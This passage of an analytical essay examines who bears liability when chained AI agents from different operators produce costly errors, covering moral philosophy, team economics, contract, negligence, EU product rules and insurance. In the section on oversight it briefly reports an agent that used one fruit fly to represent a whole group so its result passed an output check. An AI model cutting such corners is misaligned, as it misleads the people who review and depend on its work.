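Sometimes nobody is at fault. Suppose an operator advertises an accuracy of 98%, and its agent gets 200 of the 10,000 contracts wrong. If each mistake costs the firm $2,000, it loses $400,000 although the agent worked as advertised. Nissenbaum warned that people excuse "bugs" as an unavoidable part of software, and Cooper and colleagues think the excuse is more plausible for machine learning, where some error is normal. But they also note that what counts as an excusable error changes. Once a better tool can prevent a mistake,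 failing to use it may be negligent.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". If a machine learns from experience, its maker may be unable to predict or control what it does, so blaming the maker seems unfair. This argument is persuasive for a single surprising error, but less so when someone chooses to use an agent with a known error rate on work where each mistake costs $2,000.

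Even where there is a gap in blame, the third premise doesn't follow. A parent who did nothing wrong may still owe a neighbour an explanation and a new window after a child's accident. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain itself to another, which can question it, judge it and perhaps penalise it. People may choose the first party because it can explain what happened or because it can afford to pay.

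Whether a party caused a failure depends on what would otherwise have happened, and whether it deserves blame depends on what it knew and could have done. Who must answer for the failure is partly a choice, and the parties can make it before the work starts.

### Holding the group responsible

Some philosophers would hold the group itself responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this view in *Group Agency* (2011), partly because a group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose a contract belongs in the forecast only if it renews and the firm hasn't already paid for next year. Three agents read it:

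| | Does it renew? | Is next year unpaid? | Does it belong in the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the orchestrator takes a vote on each of the first two questions and combines the results, it includes the contract, even though two of the three agents would leave it out. List and Pettit argue that a group with a settled way of forming such judgments can be an agent in its own right and can deserve blame. They reason that if groups could not be blamed, people could organise themselves so that nobody was ever responsible.

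This suits a company better than a panel of agents, because a company lasts, owns things and can change how it makes decisions. Three agents from three operators may work together for only one afternoon, leaving no group to fine or reform afterwards. In the example, the orchestrator also chose how to combine the votes, so it is a more obvious party to hold responsible.

Thompson thinks it matters little in practice whether an organisation is a moral agent, because a court or regulator can fine it either way. Thompson objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because this condemns or excuses all its members equally. Thompson makes this complaint about the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which recommended changes to government agencies but deliberately blamed no individual.

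### Who stands behind a worker agent

At present, the agent that returned the wrong sums can't be held accountable for them. A fine deters people because they want to keep their money and remember losing it. The money in an agent's wallet belongs to its operator, and the agent usually starts each job with no memory of the last one unless its operator stores a record. A warning about fines in its instructions might make it more careful, but the warning would work just as well if nobody ever collected a fine. The developer can train the model to avoid the mistake, much as one would repair a machine, but this doesn't compensate the firm.

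Some economic models treat AI agents as workers who weigh rewards against effort. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) uses such a model and concludes that when conditions change, a designer should adjust the size of the team, not the rewards. In this model, a supervising agent also needs incentives. The assumption that agents respond to rewards fits the operators in today's markets better than the agents themselves. In the July 2026 incident, some agents gave up their own chance of passing a test to help others.

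Hadfield and Koh discuss giving agents legal personhood, as the law does with corporations, along with assets that a court could seize. The requester could then collect from the agent, but only as much as its owner had left in the agent's account. An owner who kept $1,000 in the account and withdrew the profits would be risking $1,000 on a job that could cost someone else $100,000. For now, the requester has to collect from the operator, and can recover only what the operator owes and can pay.

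### Why sharing the loss fails

Suppose 20 operators worked on the contract review and agreed to share any loss equally. One of them could have prevented the $100,000 loss by spending $10,000 on an extra check, but its share of the loss is only $5,000, so it is better off skipping the check. In general, if $n$ operators share a loss $L$ equally, each will pay for a precaution of cost $c$ only when $c<L/n$, although the precaution is worthwhile whenever $c<L$.

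Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed this kind of free riding. The theorem, as Rasmusen (1987) restates it in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, concerns teams whose members' individual efforts nobody can observe. No contract that divides the team's whole output among its members can lead all of them to make the most efficient effort. Let $x$ be the value of the output and $s_i(x)$ the amount that member $i$ receives. If the amounts change smoothly with output, each member has the right incentive only when it gains a full dollar from every extra dollar the team produces. For 20 members, this requires

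$$s_1'(x)+s_2'(x)+\dots+s_{20}'(x)=20.$$

But the amounts have to add up to $x$, so together they can rise by only one dollar for each extra dollar of output.

Making one operator bear the whole $100,000 loss restores its incentive to spend $10,000 on the check. This works well if that operator is the one that can prevent the loss. It does no good if the loss also depends on the care of the other 19, because they now bear none of it.

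Holmstrom's remedy for that case is to penalise everybody when the result falls short. If each of the 20 operators had to pay $100,000, each would have a reason to prevent the loss, but together they would pay $2 million. Somebody outside the team has to receive the difference, and Rasmusen points out that this party then gains from failure. A requester who lost $100,000 and collected $2 million would have a strong incentive to make failure more likely, for example by writing vague instructions.

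The remedy also assumes that careful work never fails by chance. If each of the 20 careful operators has a 1% chance of an accident that ruins the job, the job fails 18% of the time. Each operator then loses an average of $18,000 per job, mostly because of other operators' accidents.

Rasmusen shows that a team can sometimes do without an outsider by fining a randomly chosen member and sharing the money among the rest. This works only if members dislike risk enough or have enough to lose. An operator that cares only about its average profit would treat a one-in-twenty chance of losing $100,000 the same as a certain loss of $5,000, and would still skip the check. The member who is fined probably did nothing to cause the failure, and Rasmusen acknowledges that people may find such punishments morally distressing.

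None of this arises if one company runs all 20 agents, because that company bears the entire loss. It may still struggle to control its agents, as Hadfield and Koh note, but it has a strong incentive to try.

### Choosing the party that answers

In an open market, somebody has to take that company's place. The table compares the candidates, using the mismatched sums as the example.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it can afford |
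|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Last year's payments and the finished total | The question it asks and whether it acts on the answer | Often the whole loss, which it bears anyway unless a contract says otherwise |
| Orchestrator | Both instructions and every answer | The instructions, the required fields and the choice of operators | A large vendor could pay, but a small one might go bankrupt |
| Platform | Ratings, payments and complaints from many jobs | Who may join, what deposit they pay and how much work gets audited | It can spread losses over many jobs through its fees |
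| Operator | Its own instructions, tools and trace | Its model and how carefully its agent works | Often very little |
| Model developer | Its training methods, and any recurring mistakes that customers report | The model, for all its customers at once | Usually the most |

If the requester bears every loss, it will check the total, but the sellers will have little reason to avoid mistakes they could have prevented more easily than the requester. It makes more sense for the requester to bear the loss when the victim is an outsider. For example, a supplier whose contract is wrongly cancelled because of the forecast had no part in hiring the agents, and the firm chose to act on the result.

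The model developer has money and can correct a mistake that every agent using its model makes, but it doesn't know what each job involves. If it had to cover every loss, someone labelling holiday photographs would pay higher prices because other customers were forecasting $100 million budgets. Cooper and colleagues suggest that some of the blame may fall on a developer that doesn't specify what its model is suitable for, which seems a fairer limit on its liability.

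A platform that had to pay for every bad job would need to inspect confidential contracts or turn away small operators. It can more reasonably be held responsible for what it controls, such as fake ratings or one owner posing as five. An operator can be held responsible for its own piece of the work, but the second operator couldn't see the first one's instructions, so making it pay for the mismatch wouldn't prevent another mismatch. The operator might also close and return under another name.

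That leaves the orchestrator, which could have prevented the mismatch by adding one required field. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. That will usually be the orchestrator when errors arise from joining the pieces. But the orchestrator would also have to pay for mistakes made inside agents that it can't inspect.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh identified a more general version of this problem in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). Each company may know its immediate suppliers and customers but little about anyone further along the chain, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". No single company can therefore see everything that responsibility for the whole chain covers.

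I think the orchestrator should still answer to the requester for the whole result, because it can choose its operators, demand deposits and give two agents the same 20 contracts. It can then try to recover the loss from an operator whose piece was wrong, but this won't always work because failure attribution is often inaccurate. If the orchestrator can prove an operator's fault in only half of the cases, it will have to bear the loss in the other half, which gives it a reason to insist on better traces.

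For liability to work, the orchestrator also needs enough money to pay for the losses it causes. If it has only $20,000, a $100,000 loss costs it at most $20,000, so it won't spend $30,000 to prevent the loss. Insurance could cover the rest, as long as careless orchestrators pay higher premiums. A requester that runs its own orchestrator has nobody else to hold liable when the instructions don't match.

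### Guarantee the work or stop

Long chains of delegation need a rule for who is responsible when a subcontractor fails. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes that responsibility should follow the contracts. Each party would make its claim against the party it hired, which could not escape responsibility by blaming its own subcontractor.

They also propose "liability firebreaks" at certain points in the chain, where an agent must either take full responsibility for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human at the top for new authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as making a payment, than for drafting an email. Since the agent has no money of its own, its operator has to give the guarantee, and the contract should state how much the agent may promise.

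If 1% of the answers are wrong and each mistake costs $2,000, taking full responsibility for a contract costs the operator $20 on average, or 200 times the 10 cents it earns. Unless the requester pays far more or accepts a cap, a sensible operator will have its agent stop and ask for approval every time. But if agents stop on even 5% of the contracts, somebody receives 500 requests, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests start approving them out of habit. The best place for a firebreak in the contract review is probably just before the total goes to the finance director, where a single decision puts a lot of money at risk.

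To back up these promises, they suggest that operators put down a deposit before starting. The requester can challenge the work during a fixed period by putting down a matching deposit, and a panel of people or AI agents settles disputes that software can't. This would work for the $200 million total, because somebody noticed it within days. If a missed renewal comes to light only after that period, the proposal would lower the operator's reputation, but the firm wouldn't get the deposit.

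### The person who signs off

Companies often avoid these arrangements by having an employee approve the agents' work, which gives them a named person to hold responsible if something goes wrong. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. One of Elish's examples is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane with unreliable readings.

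Suppose the firm gives its lawyer one eight-hour day to approve all 10,000 answers. The lawyer then has less than three seconds per contract, when a proper reading takes ten minutes. The finance director can learn almost nothing about the answers from the lawyer's signature, but the lawyer may still lose their job over them.

Traces alone don't solve this, because they can take a long time to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

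Passi and Singh also did fieldwork in a biology laboratory where researchers were testing AI agents. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its results fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed a check of the output. When the researchers examined how it had worked, they found it had used one fly to represent the whole group, which happened to be close to the average. In another task, the researchers worried that an agent moving data between two programming languages could shift every label by one video frame and still produce a plausible graph.

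The specialists had designed the tasks themselves and had time to investigate. The fieldwork is good evidence that checking agents' work is hard, but it doesn't include a case in which a reviewer took the blame for an agent's failure. Passi and Singh argue that reviewers need to understand what the agent can do, see what it did, control how it works and be able to step in before the damage is done. Companies tend to provide a way to step in, such as a pause button, but neglect the first two needs. Passi and Singh want employers to give reviewers time, training and authority, and to secure access to the relevant logs before adopting an agent.

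Thompson's solution to the problem of many hands is to appoint particular people as overseers in advance and hold them responsible for the design of the process. Many small lapses can cause a harm far greater than any one person's fault, but somebody could usually have changed the procedure that let them accumulate. Overseers should know the organisation well and be independent of the people they oversee, but these requirements conflict because the people who know it best often have friends there. In the contract review, the overseer could be a lawyer with 50 hours to audit 300 randomly chosen contracts, access to the traces and the power to hold back the forecast. It would be fair to blame this lawyer for a badly designed audit, but not for every wrong answer among the other 9,700 contracts.

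## How the law assigns liability along the chain

Appointing an overseer may prevent the next bad forecast, but the firm needs a legal claim against somebody to recover the $100,000 in interest it lost on this one. The table outlines four possibilities. The first three rows follow the general pattern in England and the United States, and the last follows the European Union's new rules.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Whom it reaches | How splitting the work gets in the way |
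|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A broken promise that caused a foreseeable loss | The company the claimant hired | Every operator may have kept its own promise |
| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness, and harm that resulted | Anyone who owed the claimant a duty | Distant operators seldom owe a duty to prevent purely financial loss |
| Agency law | That the wrongdoer acted for another company and under its control | The company it acted for | Operators usually work as independent contractors |
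| Product liability | A defect that caused certain kinds of harm | Makers of the product and its components | A component may be harmless until somebody connects it to another |

### Contract

The firm's simplest claim is against the company that sold it the review. Under *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854 that American courts also follow, the firm can recover losses that ordinarily result from this kind of breach of contract, or that both sides had in mind when they made the contract. An orchestrator that knew the total was for next year's budget should have expected that the firm might move money because of it.

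Whether a company has breached its contract depends on what it promised. A company that sells a service usually promises only reasonable care and skill, unless the contract guarantees a result. An orchestrator may meet that standard even if its agents get 2% of the contracts wrong, but it probably doesn't if it gives two agents incompatible instructions and adds up their answers.

The firm generally can't sue the second operator for breach, because the firm's contract is with the orchestrator. The orchestrator can sue the operator, but the operator reported "the value of the contract" as instructed, so the loss stays with the orchestrator. The economic argument in the previous section also placed the loss there. If the firm had run its own orchestrator and hired 20 operators directly, it might have had no claim for breach against any of them.

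An operator that did make a mistake can also argue that it had no reason to expect a loss of $100,000, because it received only a batch of contracts and a request for sums.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that 49 American states have adopted, two parties' software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did.

But many software contracts cap liability at the fees paid and exclude indirect losses. Suppose the orchestrator charges the firm $5,000 and pays each of two operators $500. If every contract has such a cap, the firm can recover at most $5,000 of its $100,000 loss, and the orchestrator can recover at most $500 from an operator at fault. American courts usually enforce caps between businesses, with exceptions such as fraud. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a cap in a seller's standard terms to be reasonable.

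A requester with enough bargaining power can ask for a higher cap or for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover particular losses. It can also require the orchestrator to put the same duties into every subcontract, as with record-keeping.

### Negligence

A negligence claim doesn't require a contract, so the firm could bring one against an operator it never hired. However, courts are reluctant to hold people liable for carelessness that causes a stranger financial loss but no injury or property damage, because a single wrong figure could be passed on repeatedly and make its author liable to an unlimited number of people.

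One exception covers information that someone provides for another person to rely on. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords accepted that a bank could owe a duty of care to a company that relied on its credit reference, although a disclaimer protected the bank. American courts recognise a similar duty. The duty fits an orchestrator that gives a total to a finance director better than it fits an operator that returns 5,000 sums for an unnamed client.

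The firm also has to show who caused the loss. In the example of the scanned Portuguese contract, any of three operators could have misread the fee. If all three are equally likely to have done it, the firm can't show that any particular one was more likely than not to blame, so it loses all three claims even though one of the operators certainly made the mistake.

Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The Supreme Court of California held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the pellet wasn't his. But both hunters had been careless, whereas two of the three operators may have done nothing wrong. *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) is closer to the firm's situation. A patient had his appendix removed under anaesthetic and woke with an injured shoulder, and the same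 court required the doctors and nurses who had cared for him to explain what had happened. The firm is in a similar position because it can't see the operators' private traces. Still, courts have rarely applied *Ybarra* outside medical cases, so the firm would be unwise to rely on it.

When several companies are liable, the firm also needs to know how much it can collect from each. Suppose a court finds the orchestrator 80% responsible and an operator 20%, and the orchestrator is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the firm can collect the whole $100,000 from the operator, which then has a claim against the bankrupt orchestrator. Under several liability, the operator pays $20,000 and the firm bears the other $80,000. English courts generally apply joint and several liability when several parties cause the same loss, but many American states have restricted it.

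### Agency law

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. AI agents don't qualify. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An operator is therefore responsible for using its program much as it would be for using any other tool.

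This also means a company can sometimes be bound by a deal its software made. In the negotiation described earlier, a supplier's AI agent agreed to pay $24,000 in compensation. If the supplier had presented the agent as authorized to settle the dispute, a court would probably enforce the agreement, even if the supplier had privately told the agent not to agree to more than $10,000.

Employers have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but a company usually doesn't have to pay for those of another company it hires as an independent contractor. To distinguish employees from contractors, courts look mainly at who controls how they do the work. An operator that chooses its own model, writes its own instructions and keeps its trace private looks like an independent contractor. An orchestrator that inspects traces and dictates methods will probably catch more mistakes,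 but it also gives a claimant better evidence of control.

The firm doesn't need this argument against an orchestrator it hired, because a company that subcontracts a promise normally remains bound by it. The argument matters more to outsiders, such as a supplier whose contract the firm wrongly cancels because of an agent's mistake. The supplier can sue the firm for breach, but it would struggle to hold the orchestrator liable.

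A company that supplies AI can sometimes be an agent in the legal sense. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant's claim under discrimination statutes to proceed on the theory that Workday, whose software screens applications, had acted as an agent of the employers that used it. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

### The new European rules on defective products

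The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took all reasonable care. Member states must write its rules into national law by 9 December 2026.

The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff of 9 December would have left products released on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, so the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date in May. Older agents stay under the 1985 rules unless an update or continued learning changes them so substantially that they count as new products.

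Under the EU directive, software is a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. According to its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the rules), information and services as such are not products. An agent that a customer operates online is therefore probably a product, while a finished contract review looks more like a service. It is less clear how a court would treat an agent hired for a single task.

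None of this helps the firm recover its $100,000. Only natural persons can claim, not companies, and the directive covers three kinds of harm:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except property used exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for work

The recitals also exclude pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from one of these harms. Missed renewals, wrong forecasts and deleted business records fall outside the directive, so it covers very little of the work in an agent market where businesses hire each other.

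How the law assigns liability matters more when agents control things in people's homes. Suppose a company sells a home assistant that runs a boiler and uses another company's agent to look up the right water pressure. The lookup agent returns 22, meaning pounds per square inch. The assistant reads this as 22 bar, a unit about 14.5 times larger, and the boiler bursts and floods the house.

The owner can claim from the assistant's manufacturer, which is liable for defective components that it integrated or allowed somebody else to integrate. A component's maker can also be liable, but it has a defence if the defect resulted from the design of the whole product or from the manufacturer's instructions. If the manufacturer asked for "the pressure" without specifying a unit, the lookup agent's maker would probably avoid liability.

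If the lookup agent had misread the boiler's manual, both companies could be jointly and severally liable, so the owner could collect the full amount from either. No contract term could reduce that amount. The company that paid could then seek a contribution from the other, unless the manufacturer had agreed not to pursue a small software supplier. A manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes because someone else, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

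Open connections between agents make liability harder to assign. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. If the assistant is designed to hire lookup agents, its manufacturer has probably authorised the connection. If the owner adds a stranger's agent through an open standard such as A2A, the manufacturer could argue that it only made the connection possible. The owner would then have to pursue the maker of the outside agent, which may be abroad. For products from outside the EU, the importer or the maker's authorised representative can also be liable. A consumer marketplace can be liable if it made the agent look like its own product, or like one supplied under its control, and then fails to identify a responsible company within a month.

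### Proving a defect

The owner has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. This test suits errors that arise between agents, because a manufacturer has to consider more than how its agent behaves in isolation. Under the recitals, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. But it has a defence if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover.

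If the owner's claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if proof would be excessively difficult and the owner shows that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can still rebut these presumptions.

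The disclosure rules don't extend to third parties. If the lookup agent's maker holds the only useful trace, the owner has to sue that maker as well or find another way to get the trace under national law. Defendants only have to disclose evidence they have. Claims can arise up to ten years after a product's release, or 25 for some slow-developing injuries, but the AI Act only requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for six months.

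A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have given claimants, including companies, some help with claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Even under the directive, the firm would have relied mainly on its contract, because each country would have decided which losses count and an ordinary contract review would probably not have involved a high-risk system.

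### "The AI did it"

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

The bill created section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which still lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence of other parties' fault. In the contract review, the orchestrator couldn't argue in its defense that a language model had chosen the ambiguous words on its own. It could still argue that the operator should have asked what the words meant, and the operator could reply that it had no way to foresee the loss. The section doesn't create a new right to sue, so the firm would still need one of the claims described above.

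Foreseeability is also an issue in California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The state sued on 16 November and, according to the Los Angeles Times, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Even a judgment against OpenAI would do little to clarify how to divide liability between companies, because OpenAI ran all the agents involved.

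Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* (2026) that companies are liable under federal consumer protection law for what their autonomous agents do, but that federal criminal hacking laws may not cover those actions. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents, like fiduciaries, put their clients' interests first, CBS News reported in *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026).

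British regulators take a similar view of autonomy. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. Its March 2026 paper describes a "many hands problem" among the companies that provide a model, build a system on it and deploy the system. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, the paper states that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence, because a company's legal responsibilities are the same however autonomous its agent is. The DRCF also warns that companies using opaque multi-agent systems risk breaking consumer, contract and data protection law.

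On 30 October 2026, the four regulators published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. They sent a joint letter to ministers on 16 November. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain eight days later, the competition regulator, the CMA (2026), repeated that AI agents are subject to the same consumer protection rules as any other product.

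These statements are about personal agents and companies' duties to comply with regulation, so they don't settle how an orchestrator and its operators should divide a $100,000 loss. The DRCF acknowledges, in a passage the law firm Wiggin quotes, that cascading errors in multi-agent systems may make responsibility harder to establish.

### What courts have decided

PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (June 2026) called liability for harm to consumers "wide open". It is hard to tell whether any court has ruled on a chain of AI agents from different companies, partly because many business disputes end in settlement or private arbitration. The best-known decisions about automated systems involve simpler arrangements.

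In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case involved only one company.

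*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) concerned trading programs run by different parties. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's program sold currency at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. Singapore's highest court ruled that Quoine had broken its contract. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court considered what its programmer knew and believed when writing the program. That made sense because the program always responded to the same input in the same way. The same test would work poorly for a language model that writes its own offers, since the operator may not know what the offers will be.

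The closest case to the component problem is probably *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, about a chatbot app and a teenager's suicide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed, including one that treated Google as the maker of a component of the app. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court never decided whether either company was liable.

### Insurance

If the orchestrator has little money, the firm may depend on the orchestrator's insurance. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so a wrong forecast would normally fall under professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services. Older policies often don't mention AI, which leaves room for dispute over coverage.

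Some insurers have started to exclude AI-related liability. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion that also applied to professional liability. A requester should therefore read an orchestrator's policy before relying on its coverage.

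In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London also began to offer specialist policies, through a start-up called Armilla, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy might pay if an agent's accuracy fell from 98% to 90%. It would be less useful if the agent stayed at 98% and still got 200 contracts wrong, or if two agents performed as expected but reported incompatible sums.

Shared models are a particular problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 orchestrators, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $1 million in an average year and has less than a 0.2% chance of paying more than $2 million. If all the orchestrators use the same model and fail together, the average is still $1 million, but each year the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $100 million and otherwise pays nothing. It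 would need far more capital to cover that loss, and would have to charge higher premiums as a result. To set a sensible price, it also needs to know which model each operator runs, but an agent's card doesn't have to disclose this.
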